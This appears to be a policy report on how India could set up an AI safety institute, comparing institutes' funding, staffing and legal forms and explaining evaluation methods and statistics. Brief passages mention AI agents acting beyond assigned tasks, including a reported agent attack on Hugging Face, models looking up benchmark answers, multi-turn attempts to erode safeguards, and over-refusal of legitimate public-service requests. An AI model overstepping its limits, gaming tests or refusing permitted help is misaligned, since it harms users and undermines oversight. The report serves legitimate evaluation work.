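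The ministry also considers frontier risks. The same officials said that India already requires companies to report cyber incidents, including AI agents acting beyond their assigned tasks, and that they were tightening the reporting deadlines and content requirements. Shrivastava went further in his October speech, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation. The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and he objected to the two countries settling safety rules between themselves, saying that India and other countries must be part of the process.

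Better incident reports will be of limited use unless someone can investigate them. When a company reports that an AI agent has broken into another firm's computers, an official has to work out whether the cause was the model, the instructions or poor security, and whether other Indian users of the same model are at risk. India already has a national team that responds to cyber-attacks, but explaining a model's behaviour takes different skills. The institute's planned cells are a sensible place to develop them.

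## How have existing institutes been set up, paid for and staffed?

The UK built a new institute and hired more than 100 technical specialists. Most other governments started smaller, placing their institutes inside organisations that already had staff and a payroll. The institutes' budgets are modest for a national government. Hiring has been harder than funding, because people who can test a frontier model can earn much more at the companies that build them, and civil-service recruitment is slow.

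### What the institutes cost

Most of the budget figures below come from CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), a comparison by a European think tank. They are governments' initial commitments, which may differ from current spending. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, which the table shows as a yearly average.

| Country or region | Host | Legal form | Money | Date of figure |
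|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Unit of central government | Over £100 million at first; £120 million added later | 2023; October 2026 |
| US | NIST | Centre in a standards agency | $10 million a year | 2024–25 |
| EU | European Commission's digital department | Office that also regulates | €46.5 million to set up | 2024 |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Small office, with research grants run partly by an outside body | C$10 million a year | 2024–29 |
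| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University research centre | S$50 million to set up | 2022 |
| Australia | Industry ministry | Unit of a ministry | A$29.9 million in total | December 2025 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a public agency | Unclear | 2024 |
| France | Several public laboratories and agencies | Federation | Unclear | 2024 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Part of a national research institute | No details announced | 2024 |

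Kenya is missing from the table because it had no institute of its own when it joined the International Network in November 2024. It was the only founding member that was not a high-income country.

The figure most often quoted for the UK, £100 million until 2030, is misleading. CFG gives it in a summary table, and Araujo and colleagues repeat it. But in its main text, CFG describes more than £100 million as the initial investment and mentions a separate commitment to hold yearly funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. The account in the text is more plausible. Spread over seven years, £100 million is about £14 million a year, and employing 100 specialists at £100,000 each, plus pensions, would use up most of that, leaving little for computing.

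HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced in October 2026 that the British government would add another £120 million to the budget for testing, research and technical standards. If that lasts four years, the increase alone is £30 million a year, about five times the yearly average for Canada's whole institute.

Through the Alignment Project, the British institute has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams around the world, an average of about £450,000 each. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns the institute against becoming a research funder, because it should avoid overstretching its technical staff, who are its most critical asset. But for a country with few specialists, grants may be the only way to get work from people it can't hire, although someone in government still has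 to judge the results.

Headcounts differ even more than budgets. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the US institute and "dozens of researchers" at the British one. By the end of the 2025–26 financial year, the British institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, then its parent ministry. The staff figure excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams.

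### Where to put an institute

The British institute is a unit of central government with no separate legal existence. Its staff are civil servants, so it needs special permission to hire quickly or pay well. Being inside government makes secret work easier. Everyone it appoints must pass security vetting, and until August 2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Ministers can rename the institute, move it or change its priorities at any time.

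The US government put its institute in NIST, an agency that has worked on measurement since 1901. Test methods developed there can become published guidance in few steps, which is useful if standards are a large part of the institute's job. Federal pay rules limit the salaries it can offer, and because NIST is a civilian agency, the institute needs help from other departments with tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. NIST's reputation for technical neutrality should also protect the institute from political pressure, though the November 2026 reports of staff answering informally to a White House office suggest that this protection is limited.

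Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre, which already existed at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. A university can hire foreign researchers and pay academic salaries without changes to civil-service rules, and its staff are used to publishing their findings. However, an open campus is poorly suited to classified work, and the centre's independence depends on who renews its grant. CFG lists the government's media and technology regulator as the centre's parent body, so the centre may be less independent of ministers than its university setting suggests.

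Canada runs part of its research programme through CIFAR, a research organisation outside government. Scientists apply for funding and keep their university jobs, so the government does not need to match industry salaries. This arrangement suits questions that take two years to answer, but is much less suitable when a new model must be tested within days, because nobody can order a grant-holder to drop other work. India's agreements with its planned cells could reserve some staff time for urgent tests.

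South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a large state-funded research body. ETRI already has laboratories, computing and a personnel department, so a new team can start work without first building an administration. It also has its own pay scales, though the government monitors them. But ETRI also develops AI technology, so the institute's testers may have to publish bad results about a colleague's system. The institute's director needs the authority to publish such results without ETRI's approval.

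France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025 as a federation of existing bodies, including the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE and the national cybersecurity agency, without creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps to lead it, which gives it a closer connection to classified work than a university would have. The members keep their own staff and pay scales, so a federation can start almost immediately. But each member also has its own priorities, and a director who employs nobody has to persuade them to lend staff.

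India could combine parts of these designs. IndiaAI is a division of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the technology ministry that hires many of its staff on contract. IndiaAI could employ a core team outside the ordinary civil-service pay scale, and the cells could supply extra specialists. The ministry also runs C-DAC, a computing research body with its own governing council. An institute housed there would be closer to the Korean model, but C-DAC also builds AI systems, so the same concern about testing a colleague's work would arise.

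Setting up a new organisation can be faster than adapting an existing one, but it is not always. CFG reports that within 81 days of appointing its leader, the British team had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier laboratories, and that it later tripled that total. The American institute took 74 days to hire Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as its head of AI safety. The EU AI Office, which grew out of existing Commission teams, still had no head for its AI safety unit after 104 days. Singapore also adapted an existing body, but that body had already taken part in testing a frontier model for weaknesses when CFG wrote.

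These comparisons are rough. A few senior hires can sharply raise a team's combined years of experience, and the EU office was recruiting to enforce a law as well as to test models. Political backing may explain more of the British institute's speed than its legal form does. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made the project a personal priority, and CFG itself credits his support for the institute's pace.

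### How the UK recruited specialists

British law normally requires civil servants to be appointed through fair and open competition. That can take months, whereas AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked the Commission, which regulates appointments, for help.

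The law already allowed exceptions when the needs of the civil service justified them. DSIT argued that the institute's task was urgent and that no other part of government had people with the necessary skills. A department normally has to justify each appointment, but the Commission tried out "class approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of posts of an agreed type without a separate decision on each person.

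In return for this freedom, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The Commission publishes the more senior exceptions. Once the Commission was satisfied with the institute's reporting, it expanded the pilot and later offered the same approach to other organisations. Building trust gradually in this way is probably easier to copy than a permanent exemption from the rules.

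Appointments made this way are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing with a 24-month approval. The same rules cover secondments, in which someone works for the institute while remaining employed elsewhere. Secondments count as exceptions even if the person won the post in an open competition. A secondment suits an academic who wants to return to a university, but an employee on loan from an AI company would need to stay away from tests of that company's models.

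The AI Security Institute has also recruited well-known people into senior posts. Its staff listed in June 2026 included Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Senior hires like these make it easier to recruit junior staff, who want to learn from them. They may also help with access. Some laboratories told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, though CFG calls this evidence anecdotal.

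Pay was the other obstacle. In its 2025 adverts for researchers, the institute said most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a basic salary and a technical allowance. This split lets the government pay more for scarce skills without raising the salary scale for everyone else. The government also makes employer pension contributions only on the basic salary, which further limits the long-term cost.

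In its top posts, the AI Security Institute pays more for technical knowledge than for administrative rank. Its *Chief Research Officer* advert of June 2026 offered £230,000 to £240,000, plus a pension contribution of £66,631, for someone to lead the institute jointly with the director. Its *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500, at least £67,500 less. An advert for a strategy lead offered £54,415, less than a quarter of the chief research officer's salary.

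Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that even these salaries are below private-sector pay. Public service, early access to unreleased models and good colleagues presumably make up some of the difference. An institute in a middle-income country can offer public service, but it may not have early model access or good colleagues when it opens. It will therefore depend more on pay, or on a director whom specialists already want to work for.

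Nationality rules also limit whom an institute can hire. The British research post is open to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, including Indians, and the institute may be able to appoint other foreigners by a slower route. India has less freedom to recruit from its diaspora, because many Indian-born researchers abroad have taken foreign citizenship and Indian law generally bars them from government posts. A university or research company could employ them more easily, at least for work that doesn't involve secrets.

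The British exception would also be harder to defend in India. In August 2024 the federal recruitment commission advertised 45 senior government posts for outside specialists, then withdrew the advert within days. Opposition parties and some of the government's allies had objected that the scheme reserved no places for disadvantaged castes and communities. An AI institute that hires by exception should expect the same objection, and would do better to decide how reservation applies before it advertises posts.

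### Who has left

The British institute had three directors in about a year. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up in 2025 to oversee AI across the ministry, and Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that his successor is Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped to establish the institute.

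Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while still the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would move to vice-chair and also advise the government's new AI taskforce on security.

None of these people left for an AI company. Ilott and Beaumont moved to other parts of government, where their knowledge could still be useful to the institute, and Leung kept a formal role in it. There was also some continuity below them. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer in August 2026, had worked on the project since before it was an institute and had been deputy director of its research unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Still, an organisation that changes its director twice in a year has to renegotiate its priorities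 each time, and companies have to get to know each new director.

The growth in technical staff means that more people have joined than left, but it doesn't show how many left or whether they were the people the institute most needed to keep. The two-year limit on temporary appointments will add to turnover. The head of testing's appointment was approved in April 2025, so it will expire around April 2027 unless the institute finds another basis for it.

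In the US, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, shortly after the change of president, and later joined Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the centre again had no permanent leader in November 2026. Departures are especially damaging in such a small organisation. If three people leave a team of twelve, it loses a quarter of its staff, perhaps including the only person who understood its biology tests.

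A small institute can prepare for losing staff by making sure that two people can run every important test, and that the code and instructions are good enough for a newcomer to repeat it. This takes time away from new research, so a busy team will tend to put it off.

### Dependence on the government of the day

Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute as a taskforce in April 2023, without an Act of Parliament, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 a minister changed the institute's name and emphasis through a written statement to the UK Parliament. The minister also promised in the statement that the institute would test models from any country, whether open or closed.

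In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Responsibility for the institute passed to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as the government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Counting its time as a taskforce, the institute had operated under three prime ministers and four names within three and a half years.

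Reorganisation costs money even when the institute survives. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Dunlop says that restructuring departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, aligning civil servants' salaries across departments, and lost productivity. Her estimate is for whole departments, and the institute's share would be much smaller. But aligning salaries is sensitive when the institute's specialists earn far more than their new colleagues.

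Members of the House of Lords worried about delay, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member, said such a reorganisation would take twelve months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, and wanted assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The government's spokesperson replied by pointing to the new AI minister, who attends cabinet.

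The institute does not seem to have stalled since then. It had a new director within weeks and was promised more money by October. Being closer to the prime minister may even have helped, but it also ties the institute more tightly to one politician's interest in AI. A successor with other priorities could move or shrink it just as easily.

Foreign governments can also disrupt the institute's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned after 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that giving it this power would take legislation. A British statute would have strengthened the institute's position with the companies, but it could not have stopped the White House from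 making the request.

The American institute has been more exposed to domestic politics. CFG warned in 2024 that its funding depended on yearly decisions by Congress and that the coming election made its future highly uncertain. It survived the election but was renamed twice and given a mandate to protect American dominance. NIST, the agency that houses it, kept its own name and statute throughout, which shows that a respected host agency does not by itself protect an institute from such changes.

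A law can give an institute defined tasks, a budget and a duty to publish. The EU AI Office has this kind of legal backing, and CFG expected its funding to be stable as a result. But the office's slow start shows that a legal basis does not guarantee staff. In India, waiting for a statute could delay the institute for years.

A government can introduce weaker protections sooner. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute. He found that good institutional design improved resilience, meaning the ability to keep working under stress without a single point of failure, more readily than it improved legitimacy. These are one researcher's ratings of six cases, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. But it fits the British and American experience, where many of the institutes' weak points were choices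 made at the start.

For India, the most useful protection would be a grant that covers several years without annual approval. A director with a fixed term and a governing council with members from outside the ministry would make sudden changes more visible. The founding document could require the institute to publish its results by default and give a written reason for each exception. A determined minister could still override these protections, but would have to do so publicly.

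### What a 30-person institute would cost India

Two versions of a hypothetical institute each have 20 technical staff and 10 people in management, policy and administration. The first pays everyone on the civil-service scale. A mid-level government scientist in India has a basic salary of ₹78,800 a month, and allowances and pension contributions bring the yearly cost to about ₹0.2 crore (₹2 million). The second pays technical staff an average of ₹0.8 crore (about $94,000) a year, an assumption about what experienced AI engineers cost in Indian industry, and keeps the other ten people on the civil-service scale.

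Both versions rent 32 GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission and run them all year at ₹115 per GPU-hour, which costs ₹3.2 crore. They also buy access to commercial models for fifty rounds of testing a year. If each round uses a billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at an average of $5 per million, this would cost $250,000, or ₹2.1 crore at ₹85 to the dollar. The final ₹3 crore is a guess at the cost of offices, travel, secure systems and outside specialists such as doctors and translators.

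| Yearly cost in ₹ crore | Civil-service pay | Industry pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 technical staff | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 other staff | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Computing | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Access to commercial models | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Offices, travel and outside specialists | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **14.3** | **26.3** |
| Share of the Mission's 2026–27 budget of ₹1,000 crore | 1.4% | 2.6% |

The cheaper institute would cost about $1.7 million a year and the more expensive one $3.1 million, both well below the American institute's $10 million in 2024–25. But one year of the more expensive version would cost more than the ₹20.46 crore that the Mission has set aside for its whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar over five years. The government would have to increase that allocation or find the money for the institute elsewhere.

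The salary assumption affects the total most. If good technical staff cost ₹1.6 crore each, the total rises to ₹42.3 crore, or 4.2 percent of the Mission's 2026–27 budget. Civil-service pay may rise too, since a pay commission is reviewing the scales. Doubling the amount of computing would add only ₹3.2 crore. Model fees could be much higher if the institute tests agents that work for hours on each task, but companies sometimes give testers free credits.

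The Mission can afford any of these versions. During 2025–26, the government cut the Mission's budget by ₹1,200 crore, enough to run the institute for about 45 years at ₹26.3 crore a year. Paying the salaries openly would be harder. India's most senior civil servant has a basic salary of ₹250,000 a month, or ₹0.3 crore a year, so an engineer on ₹0.8 crore would earn more, even counting the civil servant's allowances. Employing the engineers through a not-for-profit company or a university would make this gap less conspicuous, and a separate technical allowance like the British one would make it easier to explain.

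A smaller team is another possibility. Eight technical staff on industry pay and four others on the civil-service scale would cost ₹7.2 crore. Adding half of the 30-person institute's budget for computing, model fees and other expenses would bring the total to a little over ₹11 crore, less than the 30-person institute would cost on civil-service pay. India's cells could supply more people when a test needs them. Twelve good people would probably get more done than thirty whom the institute can't keep, provided that it could survive losing two or three of the twelve at once.

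## What can a small institute test on its own?

A team of ten or twenty people can run automated tests on any model it can download or rent, and the software is free. The team can also run tests in Indian languages, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do for it. The difficult part is writing good questions, checking the answers in each language and asking enough questions to detect a difference between two models. Tests of dangerous biology, or of AI agents that work for hours, need money, experts and access that a small institute mostly lacks.

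### How an automated evaluation works

In an automated evaluation, software puts a set of questions to a model and grades the answers, often using a second language model. In July 2026, the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide to automated evaluation for testers independent of the company that built the model. The guide assumes that testers will use existing benchmarks and doesn't explain how to build new ones, which is a serious gap for a country with few benchmarks in its own languages.

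Suppose a state health department wants a model to answer questions from community health workers in Tamil. It has three candidates and asks the institute which is best.

The evaluator starts by writing down the purpose of the test, since this affects every later choice. Here the purpose is to choose between three models, so it is sensible to report average accuracy. If the department wanted to know whether any of the models was safe enough to use, the worst answers would matter more than the average.

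The next step is to define exactly what to measure. One definition is the share of health workers' typical questions in Tamil about pregnancy and childhood fever that the model answers completely and safely, which is more precise than "medical knowledge in Tamil". This measure still mixes two abilities, because a model can fail when it lacks medical knowledge or when it misinterprets the Tamil. The Network advises evaluators to measure such components separately, which here could mean asking the same questions in English too.

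Then the evaluator looks for a benchmark and reads some of its questions. A translated American medical exam would be a poor choice if it asks about drugs that Indian clinics don't stock. The questions also need the right difficulty. If all three models score 97 percent, the benchmark is saturated and can't help the department choose. Knowing how well human health workers do on the same questions also helps, because a score of 70 percent means little without a comparison.

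Before running any tests, the evaluator fixes the protocol, which covers prompt wording, model settings and the grading method. All three models must be graded the same way, but their prompts can differ because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The evaluator also has to decide whether a machine can grade the answers. If a machine does the grading, the Network wants a human to check a representative sample.

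A model may be capable of more than its first answers show, so evaluators adjust the prompts and settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, to bring out its full ability. They call this capability elicitation. If they tune the prompts to the particular questions in the test, the score can overstate the model's ability. To prevent this, the Network suggests trying out approaches on two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the rest and keeping the other 20 to 30 percent for the final result. It describes failure to separate the questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

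This rule leaves a small benchmark with few questions for the published score. Out of 500 Tamil questions, only 100 to 150 would count. But the Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so an institute could tune on 100 questions and keep 400 for the published score.

The test should begin with a small trial run to catch mistakes before the institute spends much money. The evaluator keeps every question and answer, the exact version of the model, the settings and the name of the company that supplied it. The supplier matters even for an open-weight model, because two companies can offer the same model with noticeably different capabilities.

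Finally, someone reads the transcripts, especially the failures. A correct answer may have lost marks because the model wrote it in an unexpected format. A model with internet access may have looked up the benchmark's answers. If the institute runs a compressed copy of a model to save memory, the copy may perform worse than the original. Comparing its score with the developer's published results is a quick check.

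### What the free tools cover

Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024, and it now comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Singapore's Moonshot is a similar tool. In June 2026 the British institute also released a collection of its working methods and some of the other software behind its tests, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. An Indian team could therefore start its first test within days of being hired, without writing its own system for querying models.

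| Step | What free tools provide | What the institute must still do |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Published guidance only | Agree with the ministry on what the result will decide |
| Define what to measure | Published guidance only | Find out what users ask and which errors matter |
| Choose and check benchmarks | Many public benchmarks in Inspect and Moonshot | Read the questions, check translations, write missing ones |
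| Fix the protocol | Components for prompts and machine grading | Choose settings and compare the grader with human judgement |
| Bring out full ability | Software for trying different prompts and settings | Keep the tuning questions separate from the final ones |
| Run and log | Nearly everything | Label each run and record why it happened |
| Debug | Viewers and searchable records | Read transcripts in every language tested |

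Inspect automatically logs each run, and its log viewer lets the evaluator open individual questions and answers. It also has tools for testing agents, including sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run code without damaging anything else. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists these features.

The tools supply most of the code, but an institute still has to work out most of what is specific to India. The tools also take effort to maintain. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) concludes that running a shared collection of tests requires specialised infrastructure, statistical care and coordination between contributors, beyond what ordinary software projects need. An Indian institute doesn't have to do all of this itself, because the *Inspect Evals* library has a register where outside developers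 can list a test and keep the code themselves. Users of Inspect abroad could then find a Tamil benchmark that an Indian university maintains.

### What to put first when resources are short

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises practical advice on this from the French institute, INESIA. It advises evaluators to establish first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. They should then begin with light testing, go deeper only where they find something, and state the limitations clearly in their report.

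In the Tamil example, the institute would first ask whether the department is free to reject a model. If the department has already signed a contract with one supplier, the institute should look for dangerous errors in that supplier's model instead of comparing three models. Two doctors could read 50 answers from each model in a few days. If one model gives harmful advice in ten of its 50 answers, the department can reject it without a larger test.

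A light test provides much weaker evidence when it finds no errors than when it finds some. A model that makes no dangerous errors in 50 answers could still make them in about 6 percent of answers, which is far too often for advice on childhood fever. The French approach works well for rejecting bad models quickly, but approving a model for risky work still requires the larger test.

RAND, the American research organisation, uses a similar ladder of evaluations, which one of its researchers describes in the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*. Tests higher on the ladder are more realistic but take more money, time and expertise. A small institute can run many tests near the bottom and should probably choose one or two a year to develop into more realistic versions.

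A small institute shouldn't save effort by skipping quality checks. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should check quality even when resources are limited, for example by analysing transcripts. Reading transcripts is slow, so a busy team is likely to skip it, but it is how the team finds out that a score is wrong.

*Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (Li et al., 2025) describes a method that asks a model only selected questions from a benchmark and predicts the remaining results from how the questions relate to each other. This could reduce model fees once an institute has results from many models. It would help less with a new Indian-language benchmark, which has no past results to learn those relationships from.

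### India's own test suite

In July 2026 a paper under the name of India's technology ministry, MeitY, presented a set of tests built on the British software. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) contains six tasks:

- multiple-choice exam questions in 29 subjects, translated from MMLU, a widely used American benchmark
- questions that reveal social bias, including bias about caste, religion, region and skin colour
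- requests about India's public digital services, some legitimate and some fraudulent
- 50 harmful requests, in English and four Indian languages, that the model should refuse
- conversations in seven languages that try to wear down the model's safeguards over three turns
- 300 open questions on Indian law, health, history, farming and government

The exam questions cover English and 15 of the 22 languages that India's constitution lists for official recognition (the "scheduled languages"). Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Maithili, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi are missing.

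The bias task adapts an American method to India. The model reads a short passage about two people, such as one from a Brahmin community and one from a Scheduled Caste, and has to say which did well in an exam. Each passage has two versions. The first doesn't contain the answer, so the right reply is that nobody can tell, and a model that names the Brahmin is relying on a stereotype. The second does contain the answer, which shows whether the model can read the passage properly.

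The task on public services is the most original. It covers Aadhaar (the national identity system), UPI (the instant payment system), Bhashini (the government's translation platform) and digital lending. A model fails if it helps someone forge an Aadhaar document or if it refuses to explain how to enrol. A standard safety test might reward a model for refusing both requests, although refusing to explain enrolment could keep an elderly villager from getting help they are entitled to.

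The software grades each answer in up to two stages. It first looks for a keyword or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. If that is inconclusive, a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges the answer. The first stage is difficult in Indian languages. The paper reports that in more than 40 percent of Indian-language answers from conversational and reasoning models, the letter appeared inside a longer phrase or explanation.

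The team tested five open-weight models on the tasks. The number after each model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Sarvam-M 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 46.2 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 80.6 | 26.2 |
| Unbiased answers | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
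| Public digital services | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Resisting repeated pressure | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Indian knowledge | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| India Fairness Index | 76.6 | 83.1 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 51.6 |

Sarvam-M, an Indian company's model, did best on Indian knowledge and had the highest average across the six tasks. But the team asked each model only five questions per task, or five per language for the exam questions, which is too few to show that this smaller local model beats larger foreign ones. A model that gets four out of five right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent.

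The perfect scores for refusing harmful requests are no more reliable. A model that complied with 45 percent of harmful requests would refuse five in a row about one time in twenty. Five requests are also too few to test each of the task's languages more than once, so the result can't show that a model is as safe in Tamil as in English.

The paper reports one statistically significant difference, on public digital services, where two models got five out of five and DeepSeek-R1 got one. The chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good models is 4.8 percent, just under the usual 5 percent limit. But the team picked the best and worst of five models after seeing the results, and did this for several tasks without correcting for the added chance of a fluke. The difference may be real, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

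The exam scores are stranger. Llama 3.1 got 0 percent in English and 60 percent in Manipuri, although models of this kind are normally much better in English. DeepSeek-R1 got 66.7 percent in Assamese and 50 percent in Hindi, which is impossible on five questions, so some of its answers must have been left out of the count. If it never finished those answers, or the software couldn't read them, its lead on this task is partly an artefact. Reading a few dozen transcripts would probably have explained both models' scores.

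Llama 3.1 also graded answers to a task it was tested on itself. The paper says a single judge can have blind spots and recommends checking its grades against those of people or a second model. This 8-billion-parameter model is a doubtful judge of answers about Indian constitutional law, since it gave its own answers only 20 percent on that task.

The India Fairness Index averages four of the tasks, leaving out Indian knowledge and resistance to pressure. The paper's abstract gives both Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 an index score of 80 percent, but its results table lists them at 76.6 and 83.1. With an average, a good exam score can also offset unsafe behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third even though it mishandled four of the five requests it received about public services.

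The team calls its figures "indicative, not definitive" and presents the trial mainly as a check that the system works, which it did. The whole trial needed one A100, a graphics processor released in 2020, so any of the institute's planned cells could repeat it. All five models were more than a year old, so testing newer ones would be an obvious next step. The team suggests at least 50 questions per task, but 50 would still leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on an 80 percent score.

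### Does India have a safety benchmark?

Three months after this paper came out, Vatsa, the IIT Jodhpur professor, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Taken literally, that was wrong. Business Standard reported that he also said no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, which is harder to dismiss. Two of the paper's six tasks adapt American benchmarks, and the testing software is British. The tasks on public services and Indian knowledge are new, but developers have little reason to use a benchmark on which nobody has yet published a reliable score.

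India can sensibly borrow the software and a good method for measuring bias, but its independent contribution should be deciding which Indian harms deserve a test. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Ashoka University and two partner organisations, makes a start by sorting AI risks in India into 37 classes. The researchers built the classes from cases, mainly in education and lending, which they grouped by how the system failed.

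They count something as a safety risk if a new version of the AI system could conceivably fix it. By this rule, a credit model that rejects people from whole districts of the Northeast is a safety risk, while mass unemployment is a wider social risk. Their list of safety risks includes speech software that misreads the filler sounds of tribal students and then switches the language of instruction, and finance chatbots that invent Reserve Bank of India circulars.

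ASTRA is a catalogue of risks, so a ministry can't use it to find out how a particular model performs. Aggarwal and colleagues don't estimate how often each harm occurs, and several entries are invented scenarios, such as a fraud ring that works out a lender's hidden rules. They deliberately leave out catastrophic risks such as loss of control, although one of the 37 classes covers models with dangerous capabilities. An institute that relied on ASTRA alone would therefore have almost nothing to say about frontier risks.

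*Inspect India Evals* is still a good source of ideas for tests. It tests whether a model will help with loan fraud, but not whether the model invents loan rules. A small team could write 300 questions about real Reserve Bank rules, add some about rules that don't exist, and count how often each model makes something up. Indian banks and their regulator could use the results immediately.

Some of ASTRA's other cases would never show up in a test of a model. School tablets that run Android 9 can't install a learning app that needs Android 11, and lessons stop when the connection is poor. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on testing complete applications, since these are what people use. For the Tamil service, this would mean testing the finished app on a health worker's phone, including the documents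 it searches and the instructions its developers added. An Indian institute is better placed to do this than a foreign one, if the ministry gives it access.

### How many questions are enough?

A benchmark score estimates how a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that scores 87 may not be any better.

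The margin of error on either side of a score is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of questions. At a pass rate of 80 percent, 100 questions give a margin of about 8 percentage points and 1,000 questions give about 2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Comparing two models takes more. Suppose one gets 80 percent right in the long run and the other 75 percent, and the institute wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this 80 percent power). If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed for each is:

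(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The institute needs about 24,000 questions for the final result to cover all 22 scheduled languages. If it follows the Network's rule of thumb and reserves only 20 to 30 percent of its questions for that result, leaving the rest for tuning, it needs 80,000 to 120,000 in total. With a fixed tuning set of 100 questions per language, it would need about 26,000.

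An evaluator can use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing the models only on those where one succeeds and the other fails. If that happens on 15 percent of questions, asking about 470 questions per language is enough, or a little over 10,000 in all.

Large differences take even fewer questions to find. Telling 80 percent from 60 percent takes about 80 questions per language, or fewer than 2,000 for all 22. This fits the French advice. An institute could first screen every language for large gaps, then write the longer tests only for languages where it finds a problem or where a ministry is about to launch a service. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a screen of 22 languages will produce about one false alarm on average, so the institute should repeat any worrying result before announcing it.

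The full set of 24,000 would not be very expensive. The estimate below assumes that translators and reviewers earn ₹500 an hour and that the institute tests five models, with five attempts at each question. It also assumes that each attempt uses 2,500 tokens for the answer and grading together, at a price of $5 per million tokens and an exchange rate of ₹85 to the dollar.

| Work | Assumption | Cost in ₹ crore |
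|---|---|---|
| Translating 24,000 questions | 15 minutes each, including a second look | 0.30 |
| Model fees for answers and grading | 600,000 attempts | 0.06 |
| Human checks | Two people read 10% of one attempt per model, 5 minutes each | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **0.46** |

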